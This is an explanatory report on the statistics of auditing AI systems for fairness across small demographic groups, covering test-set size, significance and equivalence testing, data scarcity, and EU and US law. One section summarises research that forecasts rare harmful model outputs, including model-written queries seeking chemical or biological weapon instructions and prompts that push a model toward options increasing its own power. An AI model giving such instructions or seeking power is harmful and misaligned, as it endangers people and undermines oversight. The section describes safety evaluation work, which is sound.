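Dividing patients by two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status (disabled or not) makes 2 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 96 cells. If patients were spread evenly across the cells, it would take 378,240 patients to have 3,940 in each.

Patients are never spread evenly across groups, though. Suppose half the patients are women, 2% belong to group B, a quarter are in the oldest age band and a fifth are disabled, and that these attributes are unrelated. Then one admission in 2,000 is a disabled woman from group B in the oldest band. The random sample of 197,000 admissions would include about 99 such women, of whom about 5 would deteriorate. Finding 197 who deteriorate would take nearly eight million admissions. Methods that also use data from similar groups can reduce this number, but they assume that the groups are in fact similar.

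If a group is too small, even the most extreme result isn't statistically significant evidence of unfairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many members of a group of a given size the system would have to reject before the result counted as such evidence. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of all applicants. It would reject all five members of a subgroup about 8% of the time even if it treated them like everyone else, so five rejections out of five isn't significant at the 5% level. If the tool rejects 90% of applicants, rejecting an entire subgroup is significant only if the subgroup has at least 29 members.

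### The cost of many comparisons

An auditor with 96 cells might compare the largest cell with each of the other 95. At a 5% significance level, a fair tool would produce almost five false alarms on average. An auditor who reported only the worst of them could make even a fair tool look discriminatory.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For example, *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests for gaps in both true positive and false positive rates, and so runs each test at 2.5%. With 95 comparisons, each one runs at about 0.05%, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.47. The hospital then needs this many deteriorating patients per group to tell 20% from 10%:

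| Comparisons | Significance level for each | Deteriorating patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 197 |
| 5 | 1% | 292 |
| 95 (every cell against the largest) | 0.053% | 465 |
| 4,560 (every pair of cells) | 0.0011% | 687 |

Correcting for thousands of comparisons multiplies the number of test cases needed by only about three and a half. Having fewer test cases in each group as the data is divided is a much bigger problem. But if an auditor with 197 patients per group corrects for 95 comparisons without collecting more data, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 80% to about 25%.

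Choosing a few comparisons in advance helps, although it means deciding which subgroups not to check. Choosing them after seeing the results doesn't help, because an auditor who looks at every group and then tests only the two furthest apart has in effect made all the comparisons.

A large test set can still contain few relevant cases for a small group. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether an audit's results change when the same model runs on different hardware or with different numerical rounding. One of their test sets had 19,938 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, and the task was to flag patients who would be readmitted within 30 days. In the two smallest racial groups for which they calculated error rates, only 43 stays in one group and 31 in the other were followed by readmission.

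After a change in how the hardware rounded numbers, a small language model flagged 10 instead of 11 of the 43 readmitted Hispanic stays, and 199 instead of 200 of the 1,731 readmitted White ones. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal, rose from 0.005 to 0.018. After a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs among four groups, it rose from 0.030 to 0.109, so the rounding setting made a significant gap non-significant by changing two decisions. This change in significance disappeared under an exact test, which is better suited to small counts, and the model was barely better than guessing at this task.

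The 43 stays also came from only 38 patients. Two stays by one person tend to have similar records and outcomes, so they give less information than stays by two different people. The sample-size formula assumes independent test cases, so an auditor who counts stays instead of patients will overestimate the test's power.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal treatment

Suppose the hospital has 40 deteriorating patients from each group, and the tool really does miss 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The test's power is then about 24%. In roughly three out of four such audits, the auditor would find no significant difference in a tool that misses twice as many patients in one group as in the other. (A small sample can even reverse the apparent direction of a gap, as in the reoffending simulation.)

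A conventional p-value can only be evidence against the assumption of no difference, never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* reports that scientists still routinely summarise non-significant results as "no effect", despite long-standing warnings. In an audit, this mistake favours the developer, because the less data there is on a group, the more likely the tool is to pass.

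In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose that auditors instead use equivalence testing, which Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for drug regulation. The auditor first sets a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large, rather than assuming there is no gap. The tool passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

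The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more against group B, and the other whether they rule out a gap of 5 points or more against group A. If each test has a 5% significance level, the tool passes when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.)

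Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. The tool passes if the interval is entirely inside the margin and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. Four possible audits of the alert tool show how the two kinds of test differ:

| Deteriorating patients per group | Measured miss rates, A and B | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significance test | Equivalence test, 5-point margin |
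|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% and 15% | −7.1 to 17.1 | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 10% and 11% | −1.3 to 3.3 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 1,000 | 10% and 20% | 7.4 to 12.6 | Significant | Fail |
| 10,000 | 10% and 12% | 1.3 to 2.7 | Significant | Pass |

The first two audits have the same result in the significance test, but only the second gives the hospital any reason for confidence. The last audit has the opposite problem, because a very large sample makes even a small gap significant.

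Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the tool's true miss rate is 10% in both groups, a test with a 5-point margin needs 617 deteriorating patients per group, or about 12,300 patients, to have 80% power to pass the tool. Huang and Hooker's planning formula would give 446, because it accounts for only one edge of the margin. When the true gap is zero, the interval can cross either edge, so 446 patients would provide only about 60% power. A 10-point margin would reduce the requirement to 155, but it would mean accepting a tool that might miss nearly twice as many patients in group B.

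The margin therefore matters as much as the data, and the auditor has to set it before seeing the results. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect anyone would care about. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval alongside the margin so that readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply their own.

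Zhang and Chu's results are another reason to publish the interval. They checked which of 60 pass-or-fail results, judged against a 5-point limit, changed when the model ran at lower numerical precision. Six of the 17 results whose sampling interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the data, and picking the 17 results closest to the limit would have caught the same six. Still, it suggests that a narrow pass is sensitive to numerical precision as well as to the sample of test cases.

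The choice between the two tests depends on who should have to prove what. Singh and colleagues consider the significance test suitable for outside auditors, who want to show that a system is unfair, and suggest that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses so that they can show it is fair. Huang and Hooker want the company to carry the burden of proof in any compliance audit. That seems right for a hospital tool, where patients suffer the consequences of a wrong pass. But a small group may never supply enough data for a pass, and refusing to use the tool could also harm its members if the tool would have helped them. Equivalence testing can't resolve that problem, but it does prevent the hospital from treating a lack of evidence about the group as evidence that the tool is fair.

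### When the test finds no failures

Some failures, such as a chatbot telling someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, are so serious that the auditor hopes to see none. If each answer has probability p of being unsafe, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

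The hospital's chatbot audit ran 200 prompts five times each. If all 1,000 answers were safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe answers per million. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is unsafe, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

The bound is weaker for each language. Only 100 of the 1,000 answers were in Somali, so the upper bound for Somali speakers is about 3%. Even that is optimistic, because the 100 answers came from 20 prompts, and an auditor learns little about other questions by repeating the same ones. If we count only the 20 prompts, the bound is about 14%. With only one deteriorating patient from group B, the upper bound on the miss rate is 95% even if the system correctly alerts for that patient.

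The rule also works only if the test cases are a random sample of what users will ask. An auditor who gets a thousand safe answers to polite questions can't use the rule to bound the failure rate for angry questions.

### Forecasting rare failures

When a chatbot gives a safe answer, the chance of an unsafe one may have been one in ten or one in a billion, but a pass-or-fail test gives the auditor the same result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that a small test set is unlikely to reveal.

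The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The auditor can run the query many times and count the unwanted responses. If the auditor can see the probabilities the model gives to each word, it is faster to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on those.

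Suppose the worst query in a typical 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the worst in a typical 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep falling by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The next exponents would be about 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who sent that last query 60 times would probably get the harmful answer, although the worst query in a typical 1,000 has only a 0.01% chance of producing it on each try.

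The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

The forecasts were tested on Anthropic models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to get instructions for making it. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

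When forecasts were made from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. Forecasts outside that range could be far off, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

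The method also worked fairly well for other behaviour. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely each was to make a model choose a bad option, such as one that increased the model's own power. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

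These results depend on the test queries coming from the same source as the later ones. Real users may ask about other things, and people trying to misuse a model change their approach when one fails. The largest deployments in the experiments had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, far fewer than the billions a popular model handles in a day. Because each line is based on only ten scores, an unlucky test set can shift it a lot.

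For a small group, the first assumption is the hardest to meet. If 1% of the test queries are in Somali, the ten highest scores will probably all be in other languages, and the forecast will describe the risk to everyone else. A separate forecast for Somali speakers would need several hundred Somali queries, though the auditor could run each of them as often as necessary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures the risk of a given query with fewer runs. It steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers so that they turn up more often, then corrects the count for the steering. The auditor would still need several hundred Somali queries.

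### More data or more access?

Auditors often ask companies for access to a model's internals, and companies often refuse, citing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much that access helps compared with more test cases or computing power.

To test auditing for fairness, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and deliberately made some more unequal than others. The auditor was another neural network, which estimated the gap between two groups' selection rates from 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries to a classifier. The researchers varied the auditor's size from about 500 to 200,000 parameters, and its access from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions alone to the activity of all the classifier's hidden layers.

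More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the model by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a selection-rate gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs but doesn't have enough of them. With 50 queries per group and selection rates near 50%, a gap estimated by simple counting has a standard error of 10 points, however much the auditor knows about the model's internals.

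Access mattered much more in another of their experiments, where a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance at detecting the swaps, even with 1,400 queries per model. More test cases therefore make up for limited access only if the auditor can trust the answers.

The fairness result is plausible, but the experiment was very different from a real audit. The classifiers were tiny and all the data was synthetic. Goyal and colleagues trained the auditing network on 1,155 other classifiers and gave it their true gaps, which no real auditor has. They also measured selection rates, which don't require correct answers, and drew half of every set of queries from each group. That is easy with synthetic people, but a hospital that wants 50 more patients from group B has to find them.

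## Why is test data on marginalised groups scarce?

The hospital may have trouble finding those 50 patients because the group is small. In the 2020 US census, about 690,000 people, or 0.2% of the population, gave Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander as their only race. If a hospital's patients matched the national population, it would need almost two million admissions to find 197 deteriorating patients from this group, the number an auditor needs to tell a 20% miss rate from a 10% one. A hospital in Honolulu would need far fewer admissions, so a group's rarity depends partly on where the auditor looks.

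Small numbers can't fully explain the scarcity. More than 40 million Americans are Black, yet *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) found that few people working on algorithmic fairness had direct access to data on race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services.

### People missing from the records

Auditors mostly test on records created for other purposes, such as treating patients or paying benefits. A person who avoids doctors because of the cost or for fear of deportation leaves no hospital record to test on.

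Even a census misses some groups more than others. The US Census Bureau checked its 2020 count against a separate survey and estimated a net undercount of 5.6% for American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, 5.0% for Hispanic people and 3.3% for Black people, and a net overcount of 1.6% for non-Hispanic White people. Auditors often use census figures to judge whether a test set is representative, but a test set that matched this census would underrepresent the same groups.

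Some surveys leave people out by design. The Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, doesn't cover people in prisons or nursing homes.

Past decisions also affect whose outcomes are known, since a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If it approved 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, then out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the auditor would have known outcomes for 600 from group A and 300 from group B. This makes it harder to test how well the lender's decisions work for the group it turned away more often.

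### Labels that are missing, wrong or too broad

Many organisations have plenty of records from people in a marginalised group but cannot tell which records those are. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on people's ethnic origin or race. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race unless the loan is a mortgage. They may also ask in order to test their own decisions, but few do, according to a paper by US Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, cited by AI auditors in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Slaughter suspected that lenders feared the data would encourage claims of bias against them.

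The information may also be split between sources. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, while the census records occupation and ethnicity. Neither source shows how savings vary by ethnicity within an occupation, and the bank would need that information to work out how its lending model treats each ethnic group.

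Where labels exist, they can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. A funeral director usually fills in the race on an American death certificate, sometimes without asking the family. In 2016, the US National Center for Health Statistics estimated that about 40% of American Indian and Alaska Native people were misclassified on these certificates, compared with about 3% of Hispanic people.

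Labelling errors tend to hide gaps in performance between groups. Suppose group B is 2% of a hospital's patients, and staff wrongly record 20% of them as group A and 1% of group A's patients as group B. Because group A is 49 times larger, its mislabelled patients make up 38% of those recorded as group B. If the alert tool misses 10% of deteriorating patients in group A and 40% in group B, the miss rate calculated from the records will be only about 29% for group B, provided the labelling errors are unrelated to patients' health. The measured gap shrinks from 30 points to about 18, so the auditor needs 68 deteriorating patients per group to detect it instead of 29.

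A label can also be accurate but too broad. Until 2024, US federal standards classed people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White, so an audit using the standard categories could not show whether a tool treated them worse than other White people. The government then added a separate category and gave agencies until 2029 to adopt it. Older records don't have the new label, and nobody can reliably add it without asking the people concerned. Even with the new label, the smaller groups may have too few people to test.

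### Why disability is so hard to sample

Most of these problems arise with disability, starting with how to decide who counts as disabled. Under the United Nations disability convention, disability results from the interaction between a person's long-term impairment and barriers in their surroundings. A wheelchair user may be able to use a railway's website easily but be unable to get into the station. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability rights scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that organisations often substitute health data for disability data, although disability involves more than impairment.

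The choice of survey questions can greatly change the measured size of a group. In 2022, the US Census Bureau tested new disability questions for its largest household survey. The new questions asked how much difficulty people had with each activity, and the Bureau proposed to count only those with a lot of difficulty. The share of people counted as disabled fell from 13.9% under the old questions to 8.1% under the new ones. The Bureau set the change aside after thousands of objections.

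The old questions cover six kinds of difficulty: hearing, seeing, thinking or remembering, walking, washing or dressing, and going out alone. A person can answer yes or no to each, which gives 64 patterns of answers, 63 of them with at least one yes. If 14% of a hospital's 10,000 patients are disabled, those 1,400 people average 22 per pattern, and about one of the 22 would deteriorate. In practice, most of the people would fall into a few patterns, and many patterns would be empty.

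People who report the same difficulty can need different things. Someone who uses a screen reader and someone who enlarges the text would both say they have difficulty seeing, but a chatbot with unlabelled buttons would fail only the screen reader user. No single feature makes a system work badly for all disabled people, so an average across them can hide a severe failure for some of them.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot takes spoken questions. It misunderstands 60% of questions from people with impaired speech, who make up 4% of disabled patients, and 5% of questions from everyone else, disabled or not. The error rate would then be 7.2% for disabled patients and 5% for non-disabled patients. An auditor comparing these two groups would need about 1,850 people in each to detect the gap. Comparing people who have impaired speech with everyone else would take only about ten in each group. Recruiting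 people by how they use the system is therefore much more efficient than recruiting them by whether they are disabled, but the auditor has to think of speech in advance.

Data cleaning can remove disabled people from records that originally included them. Analysts often delete values far from the average because they assume they are mistakes. Suppose applicants take an average of 30 minutes to finish an online hiring test, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A common rule deletes anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which here includes every time above 45 minutes. The rule would delete the record of an applicant who types with a head-operated switch and takes 70 minutes. If the developer cleans the test set by the same rule, auditors can't use it to see how the tool scores her. They should therefore ask to see the deleted records too.

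Including people from marginalised groups in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will work well for them. In 2019, Anhong Guo and colleagues warned that AI techniques might treat disabled people as outliers even when the training and test data included them. A model usually learns by reducing its average error, and errors on a few unusual people have little effect on that average.

Jutta Treviranus, who researches inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing several models for automated vehicles on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models' output was to drive into her. After training on more examples of wheelchair users, they gave the same output with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users face the way they are going. This is an anecdote without published figures, but it plausibly shows how adding typical members of a category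 to the training data can make a model perform worse on an unusual member.

### Undisclosed labels and unpublished counts

People often have good reasons not to disclose who they are. A 2017 survey of white-collar employees by the Center for Talent Innovation, an American research organisation, found that 30% had a disability under the federal definition. Of those, 39% had told their manager and 21% had told human resources. A company that relied on its personnel files would therefore count about 6% of such staff as disabled.

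People who disclose a disability are unlikely to be typical of disabled people. Someone who needs a ramp has more reason to tell an employer than someone whose medication controls their epilepsy. Disabled people who don't disclose remain in the audit's comparison group, which can make a real gap between disabled and non-disabled people look smaller.

Organisations also withhold small counts to stop readers from identifying individuals. The US agency that runs Medicare doesn't let people who use its data publish any count from 1 to 10. Under that rule, the hospital couldn't report that one of its 20 patients from group B deteriorated. It also couldn't report both the total and the 19 who stayed stable, because readers could subtract one from the other. If a tool misses 10% of deteriorating patients, an audit needs about 110 deteriorating patients from a group before it can publish the number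 missed. An auditor who has the original records can still run the test, so withholding counts mainly affects outsiders who want to check the results or combine them with those of other tests.

### Languages with little text

Most languages have too little digital text for an auditor to assemble a test set from existing material. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages by the amount of text and labelled data available, and 88% fell into the lowest class, with almost none. The data that appears to exist may also be unusable. Kreutzer and colleagues reported in 2022 that at least 15 of the 205 text collections they checked, each meant to be in a particular language, had no usable text. Automatic programs had gathered much of this material from the web, and a developer may never notice the problem without someone who can read the language.

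### What European law allows

European organisations face equality and data protection rules that are hard to reconcile. Equality law forbids an employer to use a hiring tool that puts an ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage, even by accident. To check for this, the employer has to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law restricts the collection and use of that information.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and analysing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists the special categories: data on a person's race or ethnicity, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Disability isn't on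 the list, but information about it will often count as health data. Sex and age aren't special categories, which helps to explain why companies have data on them more often than on race.

One exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may feel unable to refuse. Another exception, in Article 9(2)(g), covers processing for a substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in European or national law.

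Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, let companies that develop high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The article didn't cover a hospital that wanted to test a high-risk system it had bought, or the developer of a system that wasn't high-risk.

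In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One part has since advanced faster than the other.

The AI part is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation's preamble explains that bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that assess applications for public permits. However, the duty to look for bias is much narrower than the permission:

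| Organisation | Could it use Article 10(5)? | Can it use Article 4a? | Does the AI Act's bias-testing duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer (user) of a high-risk system | No | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |
| Provider or deployer of another AI system | No | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |

The dates come from *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by European safety rules, such as medical devices. Many of the duties had been due to start in August 2026. A provider can use Article 4a to prepare now, but the delay has removed a legal deadline that would have pushed it to do so.

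Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on reuse and strong privacy protections are in place, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
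- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These protections are sensible, but some make auditing harder. The ban on access by other parties could rule out an independent auditor, although it is unclear whether a contractor working under the provider's instructions would count as another party. Once the data is deleted, a later auditor may be unable to repeat the test or run a new version of the system on the same people's data.

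Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion that sensitive data be allowed only where it was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious. The final text kept the "strictly necessary" condition for everyone. Outside the provider's duties for high-risk systems, it also requires that the possible bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

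The GDPR part is still a proposal. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explained the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position. On 17 November, an item on the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

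The governments want to allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with new safeguards. They rejected a Commission proposal under which data might not count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The rejection matters for disabled people because their records are often unusual enough to identify them without a name. For now, Article 9 is unchanged, and Article 4a is the main new route for testing bias with sensitive data.

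### Changes in the United States since 2025

In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to keep, report and publish data on individual loans so that others can look for discrimination. New York's hiring audit law, by contrast, requires a comparison between groups but lets an employer leave out applicants whose sex or race it doesn't know.

The US federal government has stopped asking some questions about marginalised groups. In January 2025, an executive order barred agencies from asking for gender identity on their forms, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics then removed the question from the national survey of crime victims. General surveys already include few transgender people, and these changes leave auditors with fewer figures to compare a test set against.

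The government has also weakened a legal reason to test. A policy has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate, which is the kind of discrimination that comparing error rates is most likely to reveal. In April 2025, another executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate-impact liability from its main rule on equal credit, but that courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits disparate impact.

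Data collection has expanded where it suits the government's priorities. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Education to gather more data on university admissions, and the department set out to collect figures on applicants by race and sex. The government wanted to check whether universities were still favouring minority applicants, but researchers could use similar figures to look for bias against those applicants.

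### What practitioners report

Interviews with people who build and test AI systems suggest that the shortage is long-standing. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018). Interviewees often said that they would ideally get demographic information in the first place. A few teams had tried using the demographic make-up of whole regions or organisations instead, which one person called an intimidating research problem. Most survey respondents who answered the question said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic data would be at least very useful.

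Andrus and colleagues then interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, to find out why the data was missing. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had data on gender and age. Race was usually missing, even though practitioners in every industry considered it important. One product manager in social media said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

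The interviewees' companies generally avoided collecting sensitive data on a large scale because of the legal risk, though few interviewees thought the GDPR made collection impossible. This caution affected American teams too. Requests for new data often stalled when legal and policy staff asked whether the need to measure bias outweighed users' privacy. Outside consultants and companies that sold software to other businesses generally had very little sensitive data. These consultants and companies are often the ones who would carry out an audit before deployment.

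The situation is different in American lending, where regulators have inspected lenders for decades. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team, and nearly all believed they had to test their models for discrimination. Staff usually began by rating a model's risk, then tested it more thoroughly if its output directly affected customers. Methods varied widely between firms. Interviewees attributed the work mainly to routine inspections, in which examiners look for discrimination whether or not anyone has complained. This suggests that a permission like Article 4a will have a limited effect if nobody checks whether organisations use it.

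All these studies depend on volunteers. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people to recruit their 35 participants. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, warns that people who agree to take part may be more interested in fairness than their colleagues. If so, testing in ordinary companies is probably less common than the interviews suggest. The lending interviews also describe practice before the recent changes in federal policy.

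### Should organisations collect sensitive data?

The main argument for collecting demographic data is that an organisation can't measure discrimination against a group it can't identify. Leaving race out of a model doesn't prevent discrimination, because correlated details such as postcodes can act as a substitute. The auditors writing for IAPP say that clients' lawyers and data scientists are often stuck on how to test for bias when an audit begins. Some clients had kept so little data that they couldn't tell whether their model worked for anyone. The auditors argue that the privacy principle of collecting as little data as possible has to be weighed against fairness, which is also a privacy principle.

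The case against collecting data on marginalised groups rests partly on how governments and companies have used such records. In the German-occupied Netherlands, population registers that included religion helped the authorities find Jewish residents, about three-quarters of whom were murdered. In June 2025, the Associated Press reported that US health officials had given immigration authorities personal data on people who had enrolled for healthcare through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A promise to use data only for testing bias protects people only if every later owner, manager and government keeps it.

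Duell-Piening adds that the people whose data is in demand have the most to lose. Someone who needs an essential service may have no real choice about answering its questions. A few linked facts, such as migration background, sexual orientation and disability, can identify a person even after an organisation has removed their name. She also doubts that more data will correct bias against small, varied groups, and asks why the law should allow an intrusion with such uncertain benefits.

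That doubt applies more to training than to testing. A test can reveal a failure without showing how to fix it, and the example of impaired speech shows that a few well-chosen people may be enough. Duell-Piening also warns that others may be able to extract personal data from a trained model, but labels used only for testing never enter the model. The labels can still leak from the auditor's files, and the risk of identification remains.

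Whether collecting sensitive data is worth the risk therefore depends partly on whether the auditor can use it to answer their question. If a hospital asks its 20 patients from group B for sensitive details, it exposes them to some risk and still can't estimate the tool's miss rate. If 200 such hospitals combined their records, they would have about 4,000 such patients, enough to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%. But under Article 4a, a hospital can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so the hospitals would need another legal basis, such as each patient's explicit consent, or a way to combine results without sharing the records.

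## Which groups do published pre-deployment tests cover?

Few hospitals can combine their records, so a hospital choosing an AI tool usually depends on tests that others have run and published. Those publications seldom break results down by group. Researchers have read hundreds of such publications in medicine and hiring and counted how many do so.

If a document doesn't compare results between groups, the developer may have made the comparison and left it out, or may never have made it. A buyer can ask for unpublished figures, but if nobody ran the test, someone has to find patients before running it.

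### Medical devices

Radiology accounts for most medical AI products, and its published tests are the easiest to count. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients, before or after the products went on sale. Of these studies, 392 (72%) reported the number of patients by sex, age or race. Only 83 studies reported the product's performance for any of these groups, and six of those did not report the number of patients in each group.

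That leaves 77 studies, or 14%, with enough information for a reader to compare groups and judge how reliable the comparison is. They cover 52 products, so about four in five products had no such study. Race was the least reported category. Forty-five studies gave the racial or ethnic make-up of their patients, and eight of those also gave results for each group.

A product can have a high average detection rate and still perform much worse for some groups. Walston and colleagues work out the worst case for Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product that detected 84% of diseased patients on average. Women made up 47% of the patients. If every missed patient was a woman, the product would detect 66% of diseased women (1 − 0.16/0.47) and all diseased men. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical data set. A product could miss every diseased patient in a group that size and still detect 84%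 overall, because those misses would be less than 16% of all cases. These calculations assume that the disease is equally common in each group, and they show which gaps are possible given the published average, not which are likely.

Publishing results by group doesn't help much if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues looked at 21 data sets for products that detect tuberculosis and estimated that 14 might be too small to compare men with women. One data set had 3,047 patients, but only 0.2% of them, about six men and women combined, had tuberculosis.

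Documents from regulators come closer to showing what developers test before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each AI device it lets onto the market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the summaries for all 903 devices listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218, and were unclear for 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, 145 had information on patients by sex and 117 by age.

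The 218 devices with no clinical performance study are the clearest evidence that some tests were never run. Their makers may have tested the software in other ways, but there are no clinical study results to break down by group. The law generally allows this. About 97% of the 903 devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't make clinical testing compulsory.

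Other counts of FDA summaries found even less about race. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries gave the demographic make-up of the study population for 31 devices and separate results by group for 60. Sex was the most common comparison, with results for 49 devices, while 17 had results by race or ethnicity and one had results by skin tone. At least 29 devices therefore had results by group without the make-up of the sample, so readers cannot tell how many people in each group were tested.

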